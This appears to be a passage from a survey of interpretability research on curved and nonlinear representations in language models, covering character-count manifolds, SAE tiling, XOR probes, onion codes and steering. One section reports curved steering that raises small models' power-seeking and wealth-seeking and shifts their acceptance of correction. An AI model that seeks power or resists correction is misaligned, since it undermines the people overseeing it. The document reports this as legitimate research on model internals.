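A curve in six dimensions is a compromise in which the vectors for all counts can have similar lengths, neighbouring counts have similar vectors, and the bends keep the vectors for distant counts apart.

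*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gives another reason for curves. They let later layers compute more functions of the quantity with a dot product. If an activation contains a number z only as z itself, any dot product with it rises or falls steadily as z increases, so a single neuron cannot pick out values near 5. If the activation is (z, z²), which lies on a parabola, the weights (10, −1) give 10z − z². This is highest at z = 5, and a threshold of 24 picks out the values between 4 and 6. Modell and colleagues assume, as a working hypothesis, that networks arrange their activations to make dot products as versatile as possible.

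### Why the curve ripples

As two counts move apart, the cosine between their average activations becomes negative and then positive again, a pattern that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. They explain it as an effect of compression. In 150 dimensions, each count could be similar to its neighbours and orthogonal to all the others, but a curve in six dimensions can only approximate this arrangement.

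A circular example shows the effect. Place the point for angle θ at

(1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ) / √5.

Every point has norm 1, and the dot product of two points whose angles differ by Δ is (1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ) / 5.

| Difference in angle | 0° | 36° | 72° | 108° | 144° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |

With only cos θ and sin θ, the points would form a flat circle. The faster waves, cos 2θ and sin 2θ, make it ripple. More dimensions would allow still faster waves and a narrower peak around 0°.

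Gurnee and colleagues also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others, and the points settled into a rippled curve. In three dimensions the curve looked like the seam of a baseball, similar to the shapes Modell and colleagues had found for colours, dates and years. Gurnee and colleagues call such curves optimal, meaning optimal for a pattern of similarities they chose in advance. The simulation does not show that training a language model leads to that pattern.

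For words, the pattern could come from the training data. Karkada and colleagues derive the ripples from how often words for different times occur together. If this rate falls exponentially with the time between them, the representation contains waves of every frequency, and among the faster waves, the amplitude of the n-th is roughly proportional to 1/n. This explanation does not directly cover the character count, which the model has to calculate because it is not written in the text.

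### Ten dictionary entries for 150 counts

Gurnee and colleagues found the curve with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) that learns one dictionary for several layers. Their earlier attempts, which began with one-dimensional regression probes, had made little progress. Of the dictionary's 10 million entries, ten track the character count, each over a limited range. For example, one is active from roughly 35 to 55 characters and another from roughly 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count increases.

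For most counts, two of the entries are active, and their relative values determine the position between the two corresponding directions. The sum of the ten directions, each multiplied by its value, closely reproduces the curve, with slight kinks near the directions.

To test whether the model uses the curve's subspace, the researchers set the activation's projection onto it to zero in one early layer. This greatly increased the model's loss only where the next token was a line break. They also changed the count in the aluminum prompt by subtracting the average activation for the true count and adding the average for another count, at the last two tokens in three early layers. Doing this only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

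Like the weekday experiments, these show that the model uses the information, but not that it uses the order of the values. The attention heads that read the count provide better evidence that it uses the order.

### How attention heads compare two curves

At each line break, the model stores the width of the completed line along a second curve. Certain attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare the current count with this width to determine how close the current line is to its limit.

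In the residual stream, the probe vectors for a count and a width are most similar when the two numbers are equal, but even then their cosine is only about 0.25. A boundary head multiplies these vectors by its query and key matrices before comparing them. After this step, the highest cosine is almost 1 and occurs when the count is slightly below the width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

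Suppose both curves were circles with 2 degrees per character. A count of 45 is then at 90 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100 degrees. If the head rotates every count forward by 10 degrees, these two line up and their dot product is 1. The same rotation lines up any count with the width 5 above it, such as 75 with 80. After the rotation, a count of 20 and a width of 50 would be 50 degrees apart, with a dot product of 0.64.

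Gurnee and colleagues argue that the head could not compare the count with the width if each lay on a line, because it could only multiply them. A count of 45 and a width of 50 give a product of 2,250, while a count of 50 and a width of 100 give 5,000, although the second line of text has far more room left. However, a line can work if the activation also contains a constant, because the head can then take the dot product of (count, 1) and (1, −width), which is the count minus the width. The difficulty of keeping 150 values apart on a line is therefore a better argument for a curve.

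A single boundary head gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left, so the model uses several heads with different offsets. Each head's output varies almost entirely along one direction, but the sum of these outputs follows a two-dimensional curve that distinguishes all the distances that matter. The curve for the character count also appears only when the model adds the outputs of the main attention heads in its first layer, each of which writes roughly along one ray.

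The final decision about whether to break the line needs little curvature. Late in the model, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces. In the simplest version, the activation is (characters left, characters needed), and the weights (1, −1) subtract the second number from the first. If 8 characters are left and "aluminum" with its space needs 9, the result is −1, and a negative result means that the word does not fit. On real text, a flat boundary fitted to average activations predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Directions work well here because both numbers have a small range.

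The researchers also used their account of the mechanism to cause errors in the model's predictions. Some of the counting heads, which normally attend to the previous line break, attend to "@@" in files that list code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt, without changing the line's length, disrupted the line-break prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

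### Two descriptions of one representation

Gurnee and colleagues see the ten dictionary entries and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. A researcher can read the count from the entries' values or from the nearest point on the curve.

The geometric description can be much shorter. If the line width also had ten entries, describing a boundary head through interactions between pairs of entries could take up to 100 of them, whereas the geometric description needs only one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call unnecessary complexity in a description a "complexity tax".

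The researchers could find the shorter description here because they can calculate the character count for any text and average the activations for each value. This would be harder for a concept with no known scale, and they relied on dictionary entries alone for the steps that involve the meaning of the next word. They also acknowledge that the representations may be unusually clear because the model is so good at the task.

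### When an SAE captures a curve

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examine how SAEs divide up such curves. Take a quarter of a circle, from (1, 0) to (0, 1). An SAE could represent it in several ways:

- **Capture.** The same small group of entries rebuilds every point. Here (1, 0) and (0, 1) are enough.
- **Shattering.** Each entry covers its own stretch of the curve, with almost no overlap.
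- **Dilution.** Several partly redundant entries are active at each point, and no small group can rebuild the whole curve.

Bhalla and colleagues use "tiling" for both shattering and dilution. The sparsity penalty encourages tiling, as in the earlier experiment with an artificial circle.

A dictionary can provably capture a curve if its reconstruction error is low, some of its entries span exactly the right subspace, and its directions overlap little enough. For a curve in six dimensions, every cosine between two directions must be below 1/11, or about 0.09. Closely spaced tiles on a curve would violate this condition.

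They also trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on variables such as age, temperature and colour. For each variable, they added dictionary entries one at a time, starting with the most useful. The reconstruction kept improving well after there were more entries than dimensions the curve occupied, so the SAEs had diluted the curves across many entries. For years, many entries responded to the last digit, becoming active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

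Bhalla and colleagues suggest that tiling could also explain why SAEs trained on the same data learn different entries. One SAE might centre its entries on 10, 20 and 30 characters and another on 15, 25 and 35, and both could rebuild the curve equally well.

To recover a curve from a tiled dictionary, a researcher has to find out which entries belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped entries with similar decoder vectors, but entries at distant points on a curve can have very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which entries are active on the same tokens. They set sᵢ to 1 if entry i is active and −1 if not, and fit the Ising model from physics:

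p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ).

The number hᵢ accounts for how often entry i is active overall. Jᵢⱼ then measures the direct link between entries i and j, and is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if they tend not to be. Either sign can indicate a shared curve, because entries that capture a curve are active together, while entries that shatter it are active one at a time.

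They ran a test with the three most useful entries for each of colour, weekday and temperature. The Ising model separated the three groups clearly, as did a simpler measure of how often one entry is active when another is, but cosines between decoder vectors did not. Using only three entries per variable puts cosines at a disadvantage, because three directions evenly spaced around a circle have cosines of −0.5 with each other, and the method of Engels and colleagues relies on chains of close neighbours.

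When the researchers applied the Ising method to a whole SAE, they recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. They also found a group for measurement uncertainty in scientific texts, which they had not been looking for. They still call this kind of grouping a workaround, because entries with mixed meanings make it unreliable.

### Numbers on a helix

A model can encode one quantity along a line and several circles at once. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied addition problems a + b, with numbers from 0 to 99, in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled the activation for a number a as a weighted sum of fixed vectors, with weights a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. With only one period, the points would lie on an ordinary helix. On the circle with T = 10, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 are at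 the same point, so this circle encodes the last digit. The three numbers have different positions on the line and on the circle with T = 100.

To test the helix model, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a problem with its first number changed and replaced the activation at that number with the helix's approximation of the original number's activation. They measured how much this raised the score of the original problem's answer. The table gives the largest effect at any layer for the helix and three other approximations, as a percentage of the largest effect of the full original activation.

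| Task | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix did better than the same number of principal components. The circles did almost as well without the line, probably because the circle with T = 100 already distinguishes all the numbers. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not have this effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit an arbitrary arrangement. But the helix did worse than the principal components on division, multiplication and the simple equation, which suggests that the activations contain other structure that the model uses for those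 tasks.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add numbers by turning these circles, like the hands of a clock. The formula cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y gives the position of the sum from the positions of the two numbers. They found that a helix for a + b fits the activations at the last token well. This supports their proposal, but other methods of addition could also put the answer on a helix. A 2024 study they discuss attributes the models' arithmetic to many separate rules carried out by individual neurons.

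### Steering along a curve

Modell and colleagues prove that if the cosine between nearby points on a curve depends only on the difference in the variable, then distance along the curve is proportional to that difference. Straight-line distance can misrepresent the difference. The ends of the half-circle are about 3.14 apart along the curve but only 2 apart in a straight line. The straight path between them also passes through (0, 0), which is far from any point on the curve.

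In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the two paths in Llama 3.1 8B. Using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", they averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. To steer from one answer to another, they replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points in turn, either along the curve or along the straight line between the same two averages.

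Along the curve, the most likely answer moved through the neighbouring days in order, while along the straight line it often jumped between days that are not neighbours. Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted a curve to the model's normal output probabilities and measured how far the steered outputs were from that curve, with smaller distances meaning more normal outputs.

| Variable | Along the curve | Straight line |
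|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the straight line's score was 2.8 times as high as the curve's. Part of the curve's advantage is built into the test, because the curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, which helps explain why the model answers "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" on the way. Both paths end at the same activation, so the choice of path makes no difference if a researcher only wants to change Monday to Thursday, but it matters if they want an intermediate value.

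Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, specifying a gradual change in the output probabilities and searching for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths followed the fitted curve with an R² of 0.75 to 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. For ages, the figures were 0.47 and 0.24. This is better evidence that the curve matters to later layers, although they searched only within 32 dimensions of the subspace in which they had fitted the curve.

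Their method needs labelled values to fit the curve. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) replaces this step with a network that learns the curved surface from unlabelled activations.

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied curved steering to behaviours with no obvious scale, such as power-seeking. The method computes new coordinates from products of the numbers in the activation, moves along the difference in means in those coordinates, and converts the result back into an activation. A straight step in the new coordinates is usually a curved path in the original space. The table shows the largest increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the target behaviour, except in the last four rows, which show the increase in a language model's rating out of 100.

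| Behaviour or trait | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Llama 3.2 1B, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Accepting correction | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
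| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

Curved steering did better than straight steering in ten of the sixteen comparisons, worse in five and the same in one, although Raval and colleagues describe its advantage as consistent. Straight steering had almost no effect on the first four behaviours in Phi, so a poor choice of layer or strength for the baseline might explain some of the largest gaps.

On artificial data with adjustable curvature, the two methods performed similarly when the surface was nearly flat, but straight steering failed badly when it was strongly curved. If curvature also explains the results for language models, curved steering should have a larger advantage for behaviours whose activations have higher measured curvature, even when each method uses its own best layer and strength.

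## Information that only a nonlinear readout recovers

A linear probe could read the character count fairly well even though the count lay on a curve. For some information, no linear probe does well, even if the activation contains it exactly. The simplest example is exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an activation (a, b) stores two bits, so the four possible activations are the corners of a square. The direction (1, 0) reads a and (0, 1) reads b, but no linear probe can read their XOR. It would need low readings at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and high ones at (1, 0) and (0, 1), whereas for any dot product plus a constant, the first two readings have the same sum as the last two. The best linear probe gets three of the four corners right, for example by detecting "a or b". The colour of a disc in Othello-GPT was hard to read linearly for the same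 reason.

Adding a third dimension lets a linear probe recover XOR. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 only when both bits are 1, and the network stores this output as a third number. The activations are now (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and the probe vector (1, 1, −2) gives XOR exactly. Every other yes-or-no function of a and b also has a linear probe on these activations.

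### Exclusive-or in language models

Rohin Shah suggested that language models often make the XOR of two features linearly readable, even when it has no obvious use. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Sam Marks (2024) reported that his experiments supported Shah's claim, though he had thought it absurd and set out to refute it.

Marks took true and false statements about the locations of cities, half of them containing "not", and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. He trained linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B's activations at the final full stop. One probe was trained to detect whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present (their XOR), a property with no apparent use. If the model stored only whether each word was present, this probe could be at most about 75% accurate. Its accuracy was perfect or nearly perfect, as was that of the XOR probes for every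 other pair of features he tried. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" separately, but the XOR probe did no better than 75%, so the result depends on something the model learned.

Others had less success. One commenter used a different model and got at most 75% accuracy for the XOR of the speaker's name and the sentiment of a review. Another reported that accuracy on the small model Pythia-70M exceeded 75% only in its last layer and at one point in training.

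Marks was puzzled that linear probes often work on new kinds of text, because they should fail there if XORs were as prominent as other features. Suppose the activation is (*a*, *b*, *a* XOR *b*), and a researcher builds a probe for *a* using only texts in which *b* is 0. In these texts *a* and *a* XOR *b* are always equal, so the difference in means is (1, 0, 1). On texts in which *b* is 1, the activations are (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0), and both give a reading of 1, so the probe does not distinguish *a* = 0 from *a* = 1.

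If the third number is only half as large, the difference in means becomes (1, 0, 0.5). The readings are then 0 and 1.25 on the original texts and 0.25 and 1 on the new ones, so a threshold halfway between the original readings also classifies the new texts correctly. Marks's data fit this explanation. "Alice" and "not" each varied along one of the first three principal components, while their XOR became visible only from the sixth component onwards.

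A commenter proposed that the XOR is a by-product of imprecise computation. Suppose "Alice" adds (1, 0, 0) and "not" adds (0, 1, 0), but the two calculations interfere slightly, so texts with both give (1, 1, 0.05). The dot product with the probe vector (1, 1, −40) is then 1 for texts with only one of the two words and 0 for texts with both or neither, which is exactly the XOR. The large weight makes this probe very sensitive to noise in the third number, but it can work if the interference is consistent.

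*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) shows how a network can make XOR readable without being trained to. Newgas trained a network with 100 input bits, usually three of them active, to compute "a and b" for every pair of inputs from a single layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons. Each neuron gave each input a weight of roughly 0.1 or −0.25, so there are four types of neuron for any pair of inputs. The table shows the output of each type with a constant of 0.05, ignoring the other inputs.

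| a, b | Weights 0.1, 0.1 | Weights 0.1, −0.25 | Weights −0.25, 0.1 | Weights −0.25, −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the four columns by 4, −4, −4 and 4 and adding them gives "a and b". Multiplying them by 0, 6.67, 6.67 and −13.33 gives XOR. Each function of the two bits has a set of weights that produces it. The weights for XOR are larger, so they amplify interference from other inputs more, although averaging over many neurons of each type reduces this interference. A linear probe for XOR would therefore succeed on a network that learned only "and". For the same reason, Marks's probes do not show that LLaMA uses the XORs they found.

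### Sequences stored in layers like an onion

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, studied a case in which the network clearly does use the information. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read one token at a time and keep a single activation vector, called the state. At each step, the new state is

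(1 − z) × old state + z × new content,

where z is a gate with a value between 0 and 1 for each number in the state. The network had to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. While repeating, it received each token it produced as its next input. Networks with 48 numbers in the state repeated 95% of new sequences perfectly, those with 64 managed 97%, and larger ones made practically no errors.

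At the end of the input, the state has to contain the whole sequence. Csordás and colleagues first guessed that each position had its own subspace. To test this, they trained a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. They replaced the dimensions for some positions with those from another sequence and checked whether the network produced exactly the right mixture of the two. When this failed for the smaller networks, they tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens.

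| Numbers in the state | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair of neighbours | Onion edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The gates' behavior suggested another explanation for the small networks. In a large network, different gates closed sharply at different positions, which stored each token in its own part of the state. In a small network, all the gates closed gradually together, so the network added each token to the whole state at a smaller scale than the previous token.

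For example, suppose token A has the vector (1, 0), token B has (0, 1), and the scales for the first three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A gives

(1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0.01, 0) = (1.01, 0.1).

The first coordinate is larger, so the first token is A. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0.01, 0.1), so the second token is B. Subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0.01, 0), so the third is A again. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next.

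They learned a vector for each token from data, along with scales for the numbers in the state. Each scale could shrink exponentially with position. To change one token, they took the new token's vector minus the old one's, multiplied it by the scale for that position, and added the result to the state. In the example, changing B to A means adding 0.1 × (1, −1), which gives (1.11, 0), the state for A, A, A. These edits worked in 83% to 87% of cases for the two smallest sizes. When the parameters that control how the scale changes were fixed at 1, accuracy was 21%.

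The onion edit is not much more flexible than the linear ones. For a state of 64 numbers, it has 2,176 adjustable parameters, while a rotation in 64 dimensions alone has 2,016. The comparison with subspaces for single positions is somewhat unfair, because the single-position test changed about half the tokens at once and the onion edit changed only one. But the test with pairs also changed one token at a time and still failed in the small networks.

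The onion edit's success alone would not rule out a separate subspace for each position, because the edit also worked in large networks that have them. Csordás and colleagues suggest that it can imitate those networks' gates closely enough because the gates also close in order.

Linear probes and ordinary nonlinear probes (MLPs) that predicted all the tokens at once from a state of 64 numbers failed to recover the sequence. A probe designed to remove one layer at a time predicted 98% of the tokens correctly, so only a decoder with the right sequence of steps could recover the information.

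The onion violates only part of the definition of a linear representation. If the features are "A in position 1", "A in position 2" and so on, each adds a fixed vector whatever the other tokens are, and the onion edit relies on this. But in the example, the vectors for A in different positions have the same direction and differ only in length. Shrinking "A in position 1" to a tenth of its length produces "A in position 2", not a weaker version of the same feature. The representation therefore satisfies addition but not Olah's condition that length measures intensity, and naming a direction does not specify a feature.

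### From small recurrent networks to transformers

The small state of these GRUs strongly favors this code. Thirty tokens in nine positions would need 270 separate directions in a state of 48 or 64 numbers, but with different scales, 30 directions are enough. The task also favors the code, because the GRUs only have to produce the tokens in order and the code reveals one token at a time. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that an onion representation can't provide access to its layers in an arbitrary order.

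Transformers have less need for such a code because their attention modules can read the activations of earlier tokens, so no single activation has to store the whole text. Csordás and colleagues suspect that onions could appear in transformers, where a fairly small residual stream may have to hold a very large number of features, but they did not test this. Lee and colleagues list the onion as a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis. It is their only counterexample from a recurrent network, and the ones from transformers are circles, spirals and other shapes.

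Transformers could nevertheless read such a code. Vompa cites a proof that they can decode nonlinearly over several steps, and argues that they could therefore use features that ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs) miss. Among the SAE decoders Vompa compared, those that repeatedly subtract the strongest feature worked best on language-model activations, where feature strengths fall off steeply. This resembles peeling an onion, except that each feature still has its own direction. The comparison shows that such decoding helps researchers, but not that the model itself decodes its activations this way.

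### When a flexible decoder can find anything

Researchers who allow nonlinear readouts also need to limit them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examined a popular test of whether a network implements a particular algorithm. An invertible function, called an alignment map, turns the activation into new coordinates, some of which represent a variable in the algorithm. The researcher swaps those coordinates between two inputs, converts the result back into an activation and runs the rest of the network. The score is the share of cases in which the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap. The GRU subspace tests used this method with a rotation as the alignment map.

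Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task has a perfect map to every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all texts can.
- Every layer gives different activations for different inputs.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
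- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third conditions. Because the activation identifies the input, the map can look up what the algorithm would have computed for it. Because every desired output has some activation that produces it, the map can turn the swapped coordinates into that activation. The map then implements the algorithm, even if the network solves the task in a completely different way.

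The proof shows only that such a map exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as extreme overfitting. They therefore tested whether training can find maps that work on new examples. In one task, language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the other person's name. The proposed algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names.

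With a nonlinear map, the score was perfect for untrained Pythia models of all sizes tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. These models could not do the task, so they did not even meet the theorem's last condition. For the largest model, an eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. The score with a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's ability and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

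Training did not always find a map that worked. In another task, a small network had to judge whether two pairs of vectors were both equal or both unequal. Sutter and colleagues tried an algorithm that copied the first vector and then computed the answer, but the score stayed around 50% even with a nonlinear map. They think a more powerful map would have succeeded.

Sutter and colleagues call the choice between linear and nonlinear maps a dilemma. Linear maps may miss what the network stores nonlinearly, but unrestricted maps can make a network appear to implement an algorithm it does not use. They know of no principled way to choose a restriction between these extremes. A researcher can at least check a result by running the same readout on an untrained network, as Li and colleagues did for Othello-GPT. The evidence for the onion representation is stronger than a high score from a flexible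 map would be, because Csordás and colleagues tested a specific formula suggested by the gates.

### Who did what to whom

Relations are also hard to reconcile with the idea that an activation is a sum of feature vectors. As in the earlier example of the dog and the man, the sum records who did what to whom only if each participant has a different vector for each role. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas discuss ways a network could create such vectors.

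One way to represent which object has which role is to transform each object's vector according to its role before adding the vectors. For example, suppose a network represents a duck as (1, 0, 0, 0) and a capybara as (0, 1, 0, 0). When one animal sits on the other, the network leaves the top animal's vector unchanged and moves the first two numbers of the bottom animal's vector to the last two places. A duck on a capybara is then (1, 0, 0, 1), and a capybara on a duck is (0, 1, 1, 0).

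This is still a sum of directions, but each animal now has two directions. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. An SAE would list "duck on top" and "duck below" as separate entries, and the list would not show that they share a concept or that the same transformation relates every such pair. The number of echoes grows quickly if relations are nested. In a tree with two branches at every node, a concept can appear in eight places three levels down, so 10,000 concepts would need 80,000 vectors.

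Echoes can also make steering target the wrong vector. Suppose each activation contains a vector for the current word plus a transformed vector for the previous one. A toxicity probe trained only on activations at harmless words that follow toxic ones would find only the transformed version of the toxicity vector. Subtracting it would remove information about the previous word's toxicity but not the current word's.

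Some evidence suggests that networks use separate vectors for different roles. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trained linear probes to identify the subject, verb and object of a sentence from a single activation. The probes were highly accurate for every model tested, including when they read a language model's activation at the full stop. On number sequences, probes worked almost perfectly for simpler recurrent networks but less well for some positions in sequences stored by GRUs and similar networks.

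A relation can also be spread over several activations. For "Ann lives in Rome and Bo lives in Oslo", a model could add one arbitrary tag vector to the activations for "Ann" and "Rome" and a different one to those for "Bo" and "Oslo". An attention head could then retrieve Ann's city by matching the tags. Each tag has a direction, but that direction means nothing by itself and could be different in the next text. No probe of a single activation can recover the relation from the tags, because the relation is a match between two activations. Wattenberg and Viégas warn that researchers who look only for meaningful directions could miss such information.

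### Whether such information counts as a feature

One response is that information without a direction isn't a feature. This seems reasonable for the square, where we can say that a and b are the features and XOR is something a later layer may compute from them. But it gives odd results elsewhere. In Marks's experiment, "exactly one of 'Alice' and 'not'" would count as a feature of LLaMA because a linear probe finds it, although it has no known use. Yet in a network that stores only two bits, their XOR would not count, even if the network bases its output on it.

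The response fails for the onion representation. The state of a small GRU contains the later tokens, and the network then produces them correctly. A list of features that left those tokens out could not explain how the network produces them.

A more generous rule counts information as a feature once a later layer gives it a direction. For XOR, this happens as soon as the neuron ReLU(a + b − 1) supplies the third number. For the onion, the third token becomes linearly readable only after the network has produced and removed the first two. By then the direction represents "the next token to produce" rather than "the token in position 3". The rule doesn't describe how the network stored the information before it became linearly readable.

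This rule is also too easy to satisfy. In a language model, the log-odds between any two next words are linear in the final activation. Anything that determines the choice between two words therefore becomes linear by the final layer, however the earlier layers stored it.

The remaining option is to define a feature as whatever later components of the network extract. This would exclude the XORs that Marks found if no later component responds to them. To check, a researcher would have to remove the small difference that makes the XOR readable and see whether any later component's output changes. Marks only trained probes, so his results don't show whether later components respond to the XORs.

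The answer also depends on how much of the network counts as the reader. Two neurons, ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), can compute XOR from the square if the next layer adds their outputs. Each neuron starts with a dot product, so if the reader is a single neuron, it reads only a direction, which again makes "features are directions" true by definition. If the reader is the whole MLP, it extracts XOR. In the GRU, the output layer alone extracts only the first token from the state, but together with the repeated updates it extracts the whole sequence. Under this definition, a claim about a feature therefore has to specify the reader as well as the model and layer.

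*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026), which attributes the success of linear readouts to constraints of the architecture, discusses the logit lens. This method applies the model's own final scoring step to the activations of earlier layers, which avoids training a new decoder. But those activations normally pass through other layers before that step, so the lens can miss information that the next layer would extract.

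A fixed reader also removes some of the freedom behind the dilemma of Sutter and colleagues. An untrained Pythia model does not name the right person by itself, so by this standard, it does not use the order of the names as a feature for the task. However, their swaps also ran the rest of the network unchanged, and still got the right outputs because the map could control which activation was fed in. The reader's response is therefore good evidence only if the network could plausibly produce the edited activation from a real text.
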